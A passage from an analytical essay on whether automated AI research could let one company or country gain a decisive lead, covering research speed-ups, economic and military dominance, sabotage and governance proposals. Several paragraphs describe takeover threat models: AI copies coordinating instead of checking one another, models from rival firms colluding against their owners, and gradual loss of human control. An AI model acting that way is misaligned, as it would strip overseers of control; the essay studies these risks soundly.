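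Epoch AI tested the rediscovery of only one method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate study in July 2026 that also found a gap between engineering and research. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. The paper warns that most tests on which agents do well have answers that are easy to check.

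These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because Claude can do most of the work on many tasks in a research project without being able to run the whole project. Chan and colleagues think this gap could close soon. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing as it has recently, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to do research projects that last several months.

### Why the leader might pull away

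The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that automation widens gaps. Its fictional leading company gets the best AI researcher first and uses it to build the next one sooner. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has also raised the possibility of a small lead becoming very large once AI systems improve themselves. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the advantage of automating first gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

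METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model helps a researcher. In the November 2026 experiment, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot study covered a single task, of a kind that AI models are very good at.

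Making researchers 1.8 times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than that, because experiments still take computing power and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the overall pace of progress. It puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eightfold. Anthropic estimates that the required speed-up is roughly ten times the one it observes, which would be about fortyfold.

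A rough calculation from these guesses assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour. A 1.8-fold advantage in that speed would then make overall progress 29% faster on Redwood's figure, 22% faster on the AI Futures Project's and 12% faster on Anthropic's. If followers learned nothing from it, a leader whose models stayed four months ahead would add 1.5 to 3.5 months to its lead each year. That would matter within a few years, but it is not explosive, and the fast copying of 2022 to 2025 could easily have cancelled it out.

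The advantage could grow much larger after full automation. Suppose two developers fully automate their research four months apart and share nothing. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, the leader's software is at first less than twice as good as the follower's. About 17 months later, the leader's software has doubled nine times and the follower's only four or five times, so the leader's is more than 20 times as good. The constant lag turns into a wider gap because r is above 1, which is also the condition for progress to explode. If r were exactly 1, the ratio would stay the same, and if r were below 1, it would shrink.

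Computing power would become more important too. Today a company with few chips can still hire excellent researchers. After full automation the researchers would be AI systems, so a company with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many of the same quality, and would have a tenth of the capacity for their experiments. Chinese developers already have much less computing power than the leading American companies, so they would be at a greater disadvantage than any of those companies would be against the others.

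### Why rivals might keep up

The leading companies are automating their research at nearly the same time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Chan and colleagues report that Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Neither company has published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%, so one of the three could be well ahead without outsiders knowing.

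Their safety assessments also suggest that none is far ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon says that the model does not reach Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. Anthropic may have been slightly closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold. But each company defines its own thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

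Even if one company automates first, rivals can learn from it as long as people move between companies and customers can use its models. Anthropic clearly thinks outsiders could still learn something valuable. When METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI had sped up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

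The redactions can support either side. They show that Anthropic has knowledge its rivals lack, and that it expects this knowledge to help them if they learn it. If companies get better at keeping such secrets, automation will widen gaps more than the record of fast copying suggests.

The frictions would also affect leaders and followers differently. Diminishing returns help a follower, because the leader has to find harder improvements while the follower still has easier ones to make. A shortage of chips for experiments helps whoever has the most chips, but it would not help a company pull away from an equally rich rival. Human review slows everyone, and the company that removes it first gains speed but risks accepting exaggerated results like those in Epoch AI's test.

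### Did gaps widen in 2026?

AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research by February 2026 and about a quarter by August. If automation were already letting one company pull well ahead of its rivals, some sign might have appeared by the end of the year.

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a break in the pattern. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview in April. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's trend estimates imply that its progress became 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on whether the change began with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends heavily on a single exceptional model.

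A larger model may explain the apparent acceleration more simply than a feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. He found this kind of explanation more plausible than AI having made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, though he did not rule that out. A one-off increase in size would lift the trend only once, and a rival with enough chips could make the same increase.

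METR found a lasting speed-up when it looked at more models. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without human help. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

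However, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The difference could mean that Anthropic was accelerating faster than its rivals, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI for most of 2025, and a company that catches up will improve faster than the frontier even if it never pulls away.

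Public models do not show one company pulling away. In the autumn, Anthropic took first place from Google, and OpenAI soon roughly caught up, according to Hong. Open-weight models did not clearly fall further behind either. So the first months of substantial automation did not visibly widen the gaps between leading companies.

This evidence is recent and weak. A frontier model takes months to train, so work that AI did in August may not have affected any model released by November. Anthropic and OpenAI also had stronger unreleased models, and the gap between those could be larger than the gap between the public ones. But the near-simultaneous refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October suggest that their best internal models were close too.

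### Early jump or late feedback loop?

Whether narrow gaps are evidence against a single winner depends on how that winner would emerge. One hypothesis is that a project pulls far ahead while people still do most of the research, perhaps through a missing idea that nobody else has. Wide gaps should then have appeared at some point, possibly between 2022 and 2025. The other hypothesis is that a feedback loop starts only once AI systems do most of the research, in which case gaps should stay narrow until then.

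Bayes' rule shows how much the record should change someone's mind about each. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the chance of seeing narrow gaps from 2022 to 2025 was 80% if the world is heading for a multipolar outcome. Someone who starts with even odds between that and one of the other hypotheses should end up with

P(H | narrow gaps) = P(narrow gaps | H) / (P(narrow gaps | H) + 0.80).

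| Hypothesis compared with a multipolar outcome | Chance of narrow gaps if it is true | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump by one project | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Late feedback loop | 75% | 50% | 48% |

The same record is strong evidence against an early jump but almost no evidence against a late feedback loop. Sacks therefore went too far when he treated the clustering of models in 2025 as refuting the whole idea of a runaway leader.

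Someone who takes all three possibilities seriously should still become less confident in a single winner. If each starts with a probability of one-third, the multipolar outcome rises to 46%, the late loop rises to 43% and the early jump falls to 11%. The total probability of a single leader falls from 67% to 54%, and most of that 54% depends on automated research.

Counting each quick match as separate evidence does little to change this. If four matches were independent and each had the chances in the table, the probability of the early jump would fall below 1%, but that of the late loop only to 44%. The matches were not independent anyway, because the same suppliers, published research and movement of staff helped followers each time.

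The answer depends more on when the loop was supposed to start. Someone who expected AI to give the leader a growing advantage as early as 2025 should have given narrow gaps a lower chance. If that chance is 60% instead of 75%, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 43%. The Anthropic pitch deck made an even more definite prediction, that the best models of 2025 and 2026 would put their makers out of reach. The repeated changes of first place in 2026 count against it.

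For the same reason, 2026 is slightly better evidence than the years before it. If narrow gaps in a year of partial automation had an 80% chance given a multipolar outcome and a 60% chance given a late loop, someone who put the late loop at 48% after 2025 should now put it at about 41%. If the gaps are still narrow once AI systems do most of the research, that will be much stronger evidence against a late loop, because narrow gaps would then be far less likely under that hypothesis than under a multipolar outcome.

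## Would the best AI give its owner power over everyone else?

A decisive strategic advantage means power over other people, which time lags and score gaps between models don't measure. To gain that power, the owner of the best AI would have to use it to build better weapons or a much larger economy before rivals caught up, and find a way to counter any rival's nuclear weapons. If these steps are slow, even a long lead in AI may not bring dominance. But two countries with equally good models could end up with very unequal power if one has far more chips or puts AI to use much faster.

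### How far ahead is far enough?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no country gains from racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking. It describes progress as a series of capability levels and suggests that a leader might have to be many levels ahead to dominate its rivals, for example at level 30 while they are at level 15. Advocates of a race seem to assume that, once AI reaches some level, a lead of just one level will be enough.

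If developers climbed one level a month, a 15-level advantage would require a 15-month lead, about four times as long as OpenAI's quickest rivals needed to match its models in 2025. If they climbed ten levels a month, a six-week lead would be enough. Narrow gaps are therefore much stronger evidence against a single winner if takeoff is slow than if it is fast.

A large lead in AI might be necessary for military dominance because armies need weapons in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that an advance in AI would not quickly lead to military dominance. An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but the drones would still have to be built, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

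Rivals can also act while they are behind, for instance by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means withstanding the best-resourced state hackers. They doubt that any company could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that stole a model's parameters could match the leader's capability almost at once if it had the skill to use the model and enough chips to run it.

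An intelligence explosion could still produce a very large lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to gain an advantage. This is a reason to doubt that a company or state would end up in charge, but it gives no reassurance about the AI itself.

They call none of these points conclusive and only modestly lower their estimate of the benefits of racing. In an illustrative table of payoffs, they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint.

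Great strength does not always bring control, as the American defeat in Afghanistan showed. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, also points to the American failures in Vietnam and Iraq. However, Mateusz sets a demanding standard, requiring the leader to impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm. In all three wars the United States held back some of its power. A dictator or an AI system that did not care how many people died could take control with a smaller lead.

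### The problem of nuclear weapons

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to leap ahead very quickly, because other states could keep pace with a gradual improvement or interfere with the project before it finished. The AI would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from credibly threatening to retaliate.

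The second condition is very hard to meet. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing even one major city to do so. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8% per warhead.

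This calculation treats the warheads as independent. An attacker that disabled the command system could stop all of them at once, and a good enough missile defence could intercept the surviving warheads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list several such possibilities, including sensors that reveal every submarine and AI systems that locate every mobile launcher. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the mercy of one state.

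They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure or with a new generation of drones. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many have no ally that would use them on their behalf. A leader could therefore dominate much of the world without solving the problem of the 300 warheads.

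Nuclear states may also react well before a rival can disarm them, so even an AI lead too small to win a war could start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that merely believing a rival can find its missiles could push a government towards launching on ambiguous warnings.

### How quickly could anyone use it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if its capabilities improve fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and argue that before a new capability affects society, developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. They report that hardly anyone used reasoning models for nearly a year after the first release, until OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century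 technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

On this view, an intelligence explosion would not give the leader power over everyone else, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI. A system that redesigns itself would still need permission to run a hospital or a power grid. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

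Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that no company will soon outproduce the rest of the world, but their case is much weaker when it comes to war. They accept that military AI is an exception needing separate analysis. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) explains why armies adopt new technology faster than businesses do. Even a small advantage can decide a battle, taxpayers and civilians bear most of the harm from mistakes, and secrecy hides failures. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon tells officials that "speed wins" and threatens the resources of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. In Gaza, AI tools helped the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, although outsiders can't tell how accurate the targeting was.

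Armies are still far from fully adopting AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre estimated that AI makes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which does not have to wait for fuel, factories or transport. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise grant that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational change. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter in hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of its closest rival.

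Slow adoption can also create inequality between countries with equally good models. Scharre calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the winner will be the country that makes better use of similar technology. If that is right, the lag between their best models is a poor guide to the balance of power.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in AI would grow into lasting economic dominance. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can do. The income gap between the two economies depends on the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

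Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both in logarithms. Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λₓx + βz and dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

The two λ terms measure how each gap changes on its own. If λₓ is −0.14, the quality gap halves every five years as the follower catches up. If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research and so widens the gap further, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much AI use increases as AI improves.

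A lead can grow even if both λ terms are negative, as long as βρ is greater than λₓλ_z, which means that learning from use outweighs catching up. For example, if both λ terms are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps, measured in logarithms, eventually grow by about 10% a year. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader spends its extra income on chips, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns still more.

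Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 combinations at random from wide ranges and ran each for 20 simulated years. The main measure was how many reached a 100-fold income gap that was still growing. If the leader and follower start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that gap in 20 years.

| Leader's head start | Reached a 100-fold gap, investment adjusts slowly | Reached a 100-fold gap, investment adjusts quickly |
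|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 44.8% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 45.6% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 58.4% | 62.0% |

The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In the rest, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

In Sytsma's simulations, the length of the head start matters surprisingly little. Making it eight times as long raised the share of extreme outcomes by less than 20 percentage points. A three-month head start gave the leader an initial quality edge of only about 13% on average, yet around two runs in five still ended in a 100-fold gap. If Sytsma's assumptions about feedback are right, the narrow gaps of 2025 offer little protection against a single winner.

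However, the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. Roughly 78% of those reached the gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The headline figure of 40% to 60% therefore mostly reflects how often the simulation assumed that AI progress feeds itself. Someone who gave that assumption only a 20% chance of being true, and kept everything else the same, would get about 20%.

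The upper limit of 0.50 also comes from a calculation in which only the leader has automated AI research. A value that high is harder to defend if rivals automate it within months of each other, as the leading American companies seem to be doing. Sytsma adds that if followers caught up faster the further behind they fell, gaps would tend to settle at a very large but finite size.

A shorter summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies the model to DeepSeek. R1 narrowed the gap in capability, but China still had fewer data centres than the United States and used AI less widely. Few of the model's runs reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing AI progress, and nearly all of those did so through investment in hardware. China's shortage of chips could therefore matter even if its AI models caught up.

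Sytsma stresses that income is not the same as coercive power. The model leaves out armies, alliances and third countries. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income could still have nuclear weapons, although it might struggle to protect them from a rival that could spend 100 times as much on finding them.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A state that saw another pulling ahead in AI might try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already deters any superpower from an open bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the building. Burying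 the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime.

The gap between competitors affects both a state's motive to attack and the effect of an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state has less reason to risk war if it thinks it can win the race itself. The motive is strongest for a state that expects to fall permanently behind. Near-parity therefore makes an attack less likely, but it also leaves the leader no time to slow down for safety.

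If a state does attack, even mild sabotage can keep another state from pulling far ahead when the race is close. A hack that delays the leader by six months turns a four-month lead into a two-month deficit, whereas a leader three years ahead would still be two and a half years ahead.

Near-parity between a country's AI companies makes the country's lead harder for a rival state to destroy by sabotage. If one American company were far ahead, a rival state could set the whole country back by disabling that company's main data centres. With three or more American companies near the front, it would have to disable the data centres of all of them, which would look much more like an act of war.

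Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat of sabotage can deter the leader for long. Attacks on data centres don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which will eventually make such large sites unnecessary. AI systems might also fix security flaws so well that rivals could sabotage a project only with missiles, and a government could fire them at the wrong target or at a project it had misunderstood. Deterrence also fails if the leader does not realise that its rivals see its project as a threat.

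Another difficulty is that a state waiting for proof that its rival is pulling away may act too late. Sytsma simulated a follower that tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the income gap had reached fivefold. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

Theft and sabotage are partly alternatives. Katzke and Futerman observe that rivals can keep up by copying if spying works, and may attack if it fails. Both copying and attacking would make a single leading state less likely, but an attack could lead to war between nuclear powers. Neither would do much to stop a government from using AI against its own people.

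### Several companies under one government

The companies that have held first place since GPT-4 are all subject to the American government's authority. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to Sullivan. A customer that buys from all four gets the best model whichever of them is ahead.

The government can also pressure a company that refuses. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had limited military use of its models. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a worrying example of government control over AI companies, along with rumoured plans for licensing. Such threats are more credible when there are several equally good suppliers, because the government can replace any one of them, though replacement takes time. Less than a day after the announcement,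 the American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the start of its operations in Iran.

A government could go further and merge the companies' efforts. An American congressional commission has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea. They describe how such a programme might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to send chips to a single guarded site.

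Merging equal companies would create a lead that none of them had alone. Suppose five companies have the same algorithms and the same number of chips, and effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A merged project with all their chips would have five times the computing power of any one of them, equivalent to ln 5 / ln 24 years of progress, or about six months. A foreign developer six months behind each company would then be a year behind the merged project. This assumes that the project could use the chips as well as the companies did and lost no time or staff in the merger, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

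Such a project would also concentrate power inside the country. Katzke and Futerman warn that if an AI system could overpower foreign armies, the few people controlling it would have a similar advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. Secrecy and haste would leave courts and legislatures little chance to prevent this.

### AI systems that act together

Counting companies can be just as misleading if the eventual leader is an AI system, because a company can run many copies of one model. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and has 10,000 copies, which together would do the work of a million people. The copies could amount to one actor or 10,000, depending on whether they have the same goals and can coordinate. Relying on them to check one another would be rash, since they have the same parameters.

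Models from different companies are more likely to have different goals than models from the same company. But rivalry between companies would protect people only if one company's models were willing and able to stop another's. Equally capable models would work together as equal partners if they had more to gain from that than from obeying their owners.

Close competition might even help AI systems gain power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual takeover in which every system does what its user intends. Each company or government hands more decisions to AI because those that hand over more move faster, until people no longer have a real say. A developer with a secure lead could keep people in charge without being overtaken, but one with equally capable rivals would fall behind.

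Mateusz notes that AI could also take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being powerful enough to reliably shift the world order in one country's favour. The obstacles that keep one country from dominating others may therefore not keep AI from causing a disaster.

### A few equals above everyone else

A multipolar outcome can still leave everybody outside the leading group with very little power. If five equal companies earned all the income of the leading economy in Sytsma's model, where the income gap is 100-fold, each would have 20 times the income of the entire following economy. They could compete fiercely with each other and still decide most of what happened to everyone else.

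Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to expect less inequality than this. They write that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, and that open-weight models are also only months behind. As long as these gaps stay short, outsiders will have access to good AI, and customers who dislike one company's terms can switch to another.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. A country with a hundredth of the leaders' chips could download an equally good model and still have only one AI worker for every hundred of theirs.

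## Which governance plans depend on there being several leaders?

Many plans for governing AI work only if the leading developers remain close in capability. If several companies can build the best models, rules have to bind all of them, a company that holds back mostly just loses its place to a rival, and defences against a dangerous new capability have to be ready within months. Other plans need one company or country to have a lead long enough to use.

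### Plans that assume close rivals

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is designed for an industry with several companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties.

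When companies are comparable, regulators can compare their frameworks, and customers can switch away from a company that has a bad record. If one developer pulled far ahead, outsiders would have no similar model to compare with its own, and a $1 million fine would hardly matter to it. Its most important decisions would probably concern models it used only internally. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company must report about it.

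*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed in July, centers on the idea that restraint helps a rival. The signatories, who include Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warn that automated research could speed up AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development.

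A developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down without losing its lead, so it could no longer cite competition as a reason to rush. But it would also have less reason to join an agreement. Companies accept common limits partly because those limits hold back their competitors, and a developer with a large lead would gain little from that. If it refused to join, the agreement would leave out the most important company.

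Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to help organisations repair their software, on the assumption that attackers would soon have a similar model. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

If one developer pulled far ahead of the others, defenders would have longer to prepare for criminals with similar models, but they would depend on that developer to find the flaws. Fixing those flaws would also offer little protection against the developer itself, because its next model could find flaws that no other model could.

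### Plans that need a lead

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine what they call a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, and they think the project would be unacceptably dangerous. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep control of its AI and turn its lead into a decisive advantage. It would also have to stop anyone from using the project to seize power at home.

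The project fails at the start if rivals are close. The government would accept the risks of a race and might gain only a few months. It might not know how far ahead it was, since estimates of China's lag based on the same model can differ by half a year. Even with a long lead, the other conditions would have to hold.

A leader could instead use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed, giving a six-month pause as an example. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it to work on alignment. No company has had a lead that long since GPT-4, and the United States does not have one over China.

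Anthropic's strategy depends on having both a lead and close rivals. Amodei calls it a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in first place, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

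The strategy relies on companies competing for the same people. If a careless developer pulled far ahead, the best researchers might join it anyway, because it would have the best models and the most chips. If Anthropic pulled far ahead, its rivals' safety practices would matter less, and competition for staff would do little to restrain Anthropic itself.

### Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and Abiri's objection

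Anthropic's May paper describes two futures. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation by Chinese companies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, which gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China shifts the balance of power in its favour by adopting AI faster.

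Anthropic argues that a long lead would also make AI safer, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and that only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

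Abiri, a law professor in China, objects to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects the three premises it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that safety rules slow innovation a lot, and that racing without them makes the country safer. Against the first, he says the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

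That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to come from Arena ratings, where percentage gaps mean little. The fall in China's lag behind the United States between 2023 and early 2025 is better evidence for Abiri's argument. But the lag has since stayed at roughly four to eight months, so the United States has kept a short lead even though China soon matches each new American model.

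Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stayed close by using American chips and distilling American models, and that the US government can restrict both. It also expects an advantage in computing power to lead to an advantage in methods, especially as AI does more of the research. The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

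This claim can be checked against the formula for how far a follower with fewer chips should lag. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, an 11-fold gap in computing power gives a lag of about nine months if the follower gets new methods immediately, and 12 months if it gets them six months late. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible. A 24-month lead would require either a computing gap of more than 200-fold, even with the six-month delay, or methods that stayed secret for more than two years.

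Abiri's other objections to deregulation do not depend on how long a lead lasts. He argues that clear rules attract investment and that uncertain liability paralyses companies, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he relies on here concerns environmental law, so it provides little direct evidence about AI. Graylin gives a more relevant example in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, yet Chinese developers have stayed close behind, though they might have been closer still without that regulation.

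Anthropic's plan for keeping the lead calls for stricter chip controls, penalties for distillation and more exports of American AI. A government could do all of this while regulating its own developers more strictly, so Abiri's argument works much less well against Anthropic than against politicians who want to drop safety rules to beat China.

Anthropic and Abiri disagree about how much a lead matters. If leads keep eroding, chip controls will gain only a few months, and Anthropic's second scenario could happen despite them. If one country can take a permanent lead, Abiri can no longer dismiss the advantage of extra speed as temporary. He could still argue that a country racing without rules might lose control of the AI it builds.

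A lead also matters less if nobody can use it in time. Graylin says that American military certification can take over 12 months, and cites reports that planners of the Iran operations used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A year's lead in the laboratory could disappear before soldiers had the new model. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks.

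Even if the US led China by 24 months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be close to one another. Anthropic's argument that a close race discourages testing also applies to the race among these three companies. They could use the US lead to work on safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the government required them to.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Amodei set out three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

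On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that no new laws or real enforcement had followed by early December.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also set a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The developer could still sell the model and use older ones for research. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

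On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that, so 90 days is a long wait at the current pace. If the rule had covered these models and the wait had begun at release, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would each have had a successor before Anthropic could use them to improve future models.

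### Why one company cannot wait alone

Suppose the leader finishes training a model and a rival reaches the same level g days later. If only the leader waits w days before using its model for research, its head start shrinks to g − w days, and the rival gets ahead if w is greater than g. If a common rule makes both wait w days, the leader keeps its head start of g days.

| Rival's lag | Leader alone waits 14 days | Leader alone waits 60 days | Leader alone waits 90 days |
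|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Rival starts 7 days earlier | Rival starts 53 days earlier | Rival starts 83 days earlier |
| Three weeks | Leader starts 7 days earlier | Rival starts 39 days earlier | Rival starts 69 days earlier |
| Four months | Leader starts 106 days earlier | Leader starts 60 days earlier | Leader starts 30 days earlier |

A leader whose closest competitor was an open-weight developer four months behind could wait 90 days before using a new model for research and still be first. But the leading companies are often only weeks apart. OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 about a week after Anthropic released it, so if Anthropic alone had waited 60 days, OpenAI could have started using a comparable model for research more than seven weeks before Anthropic did.

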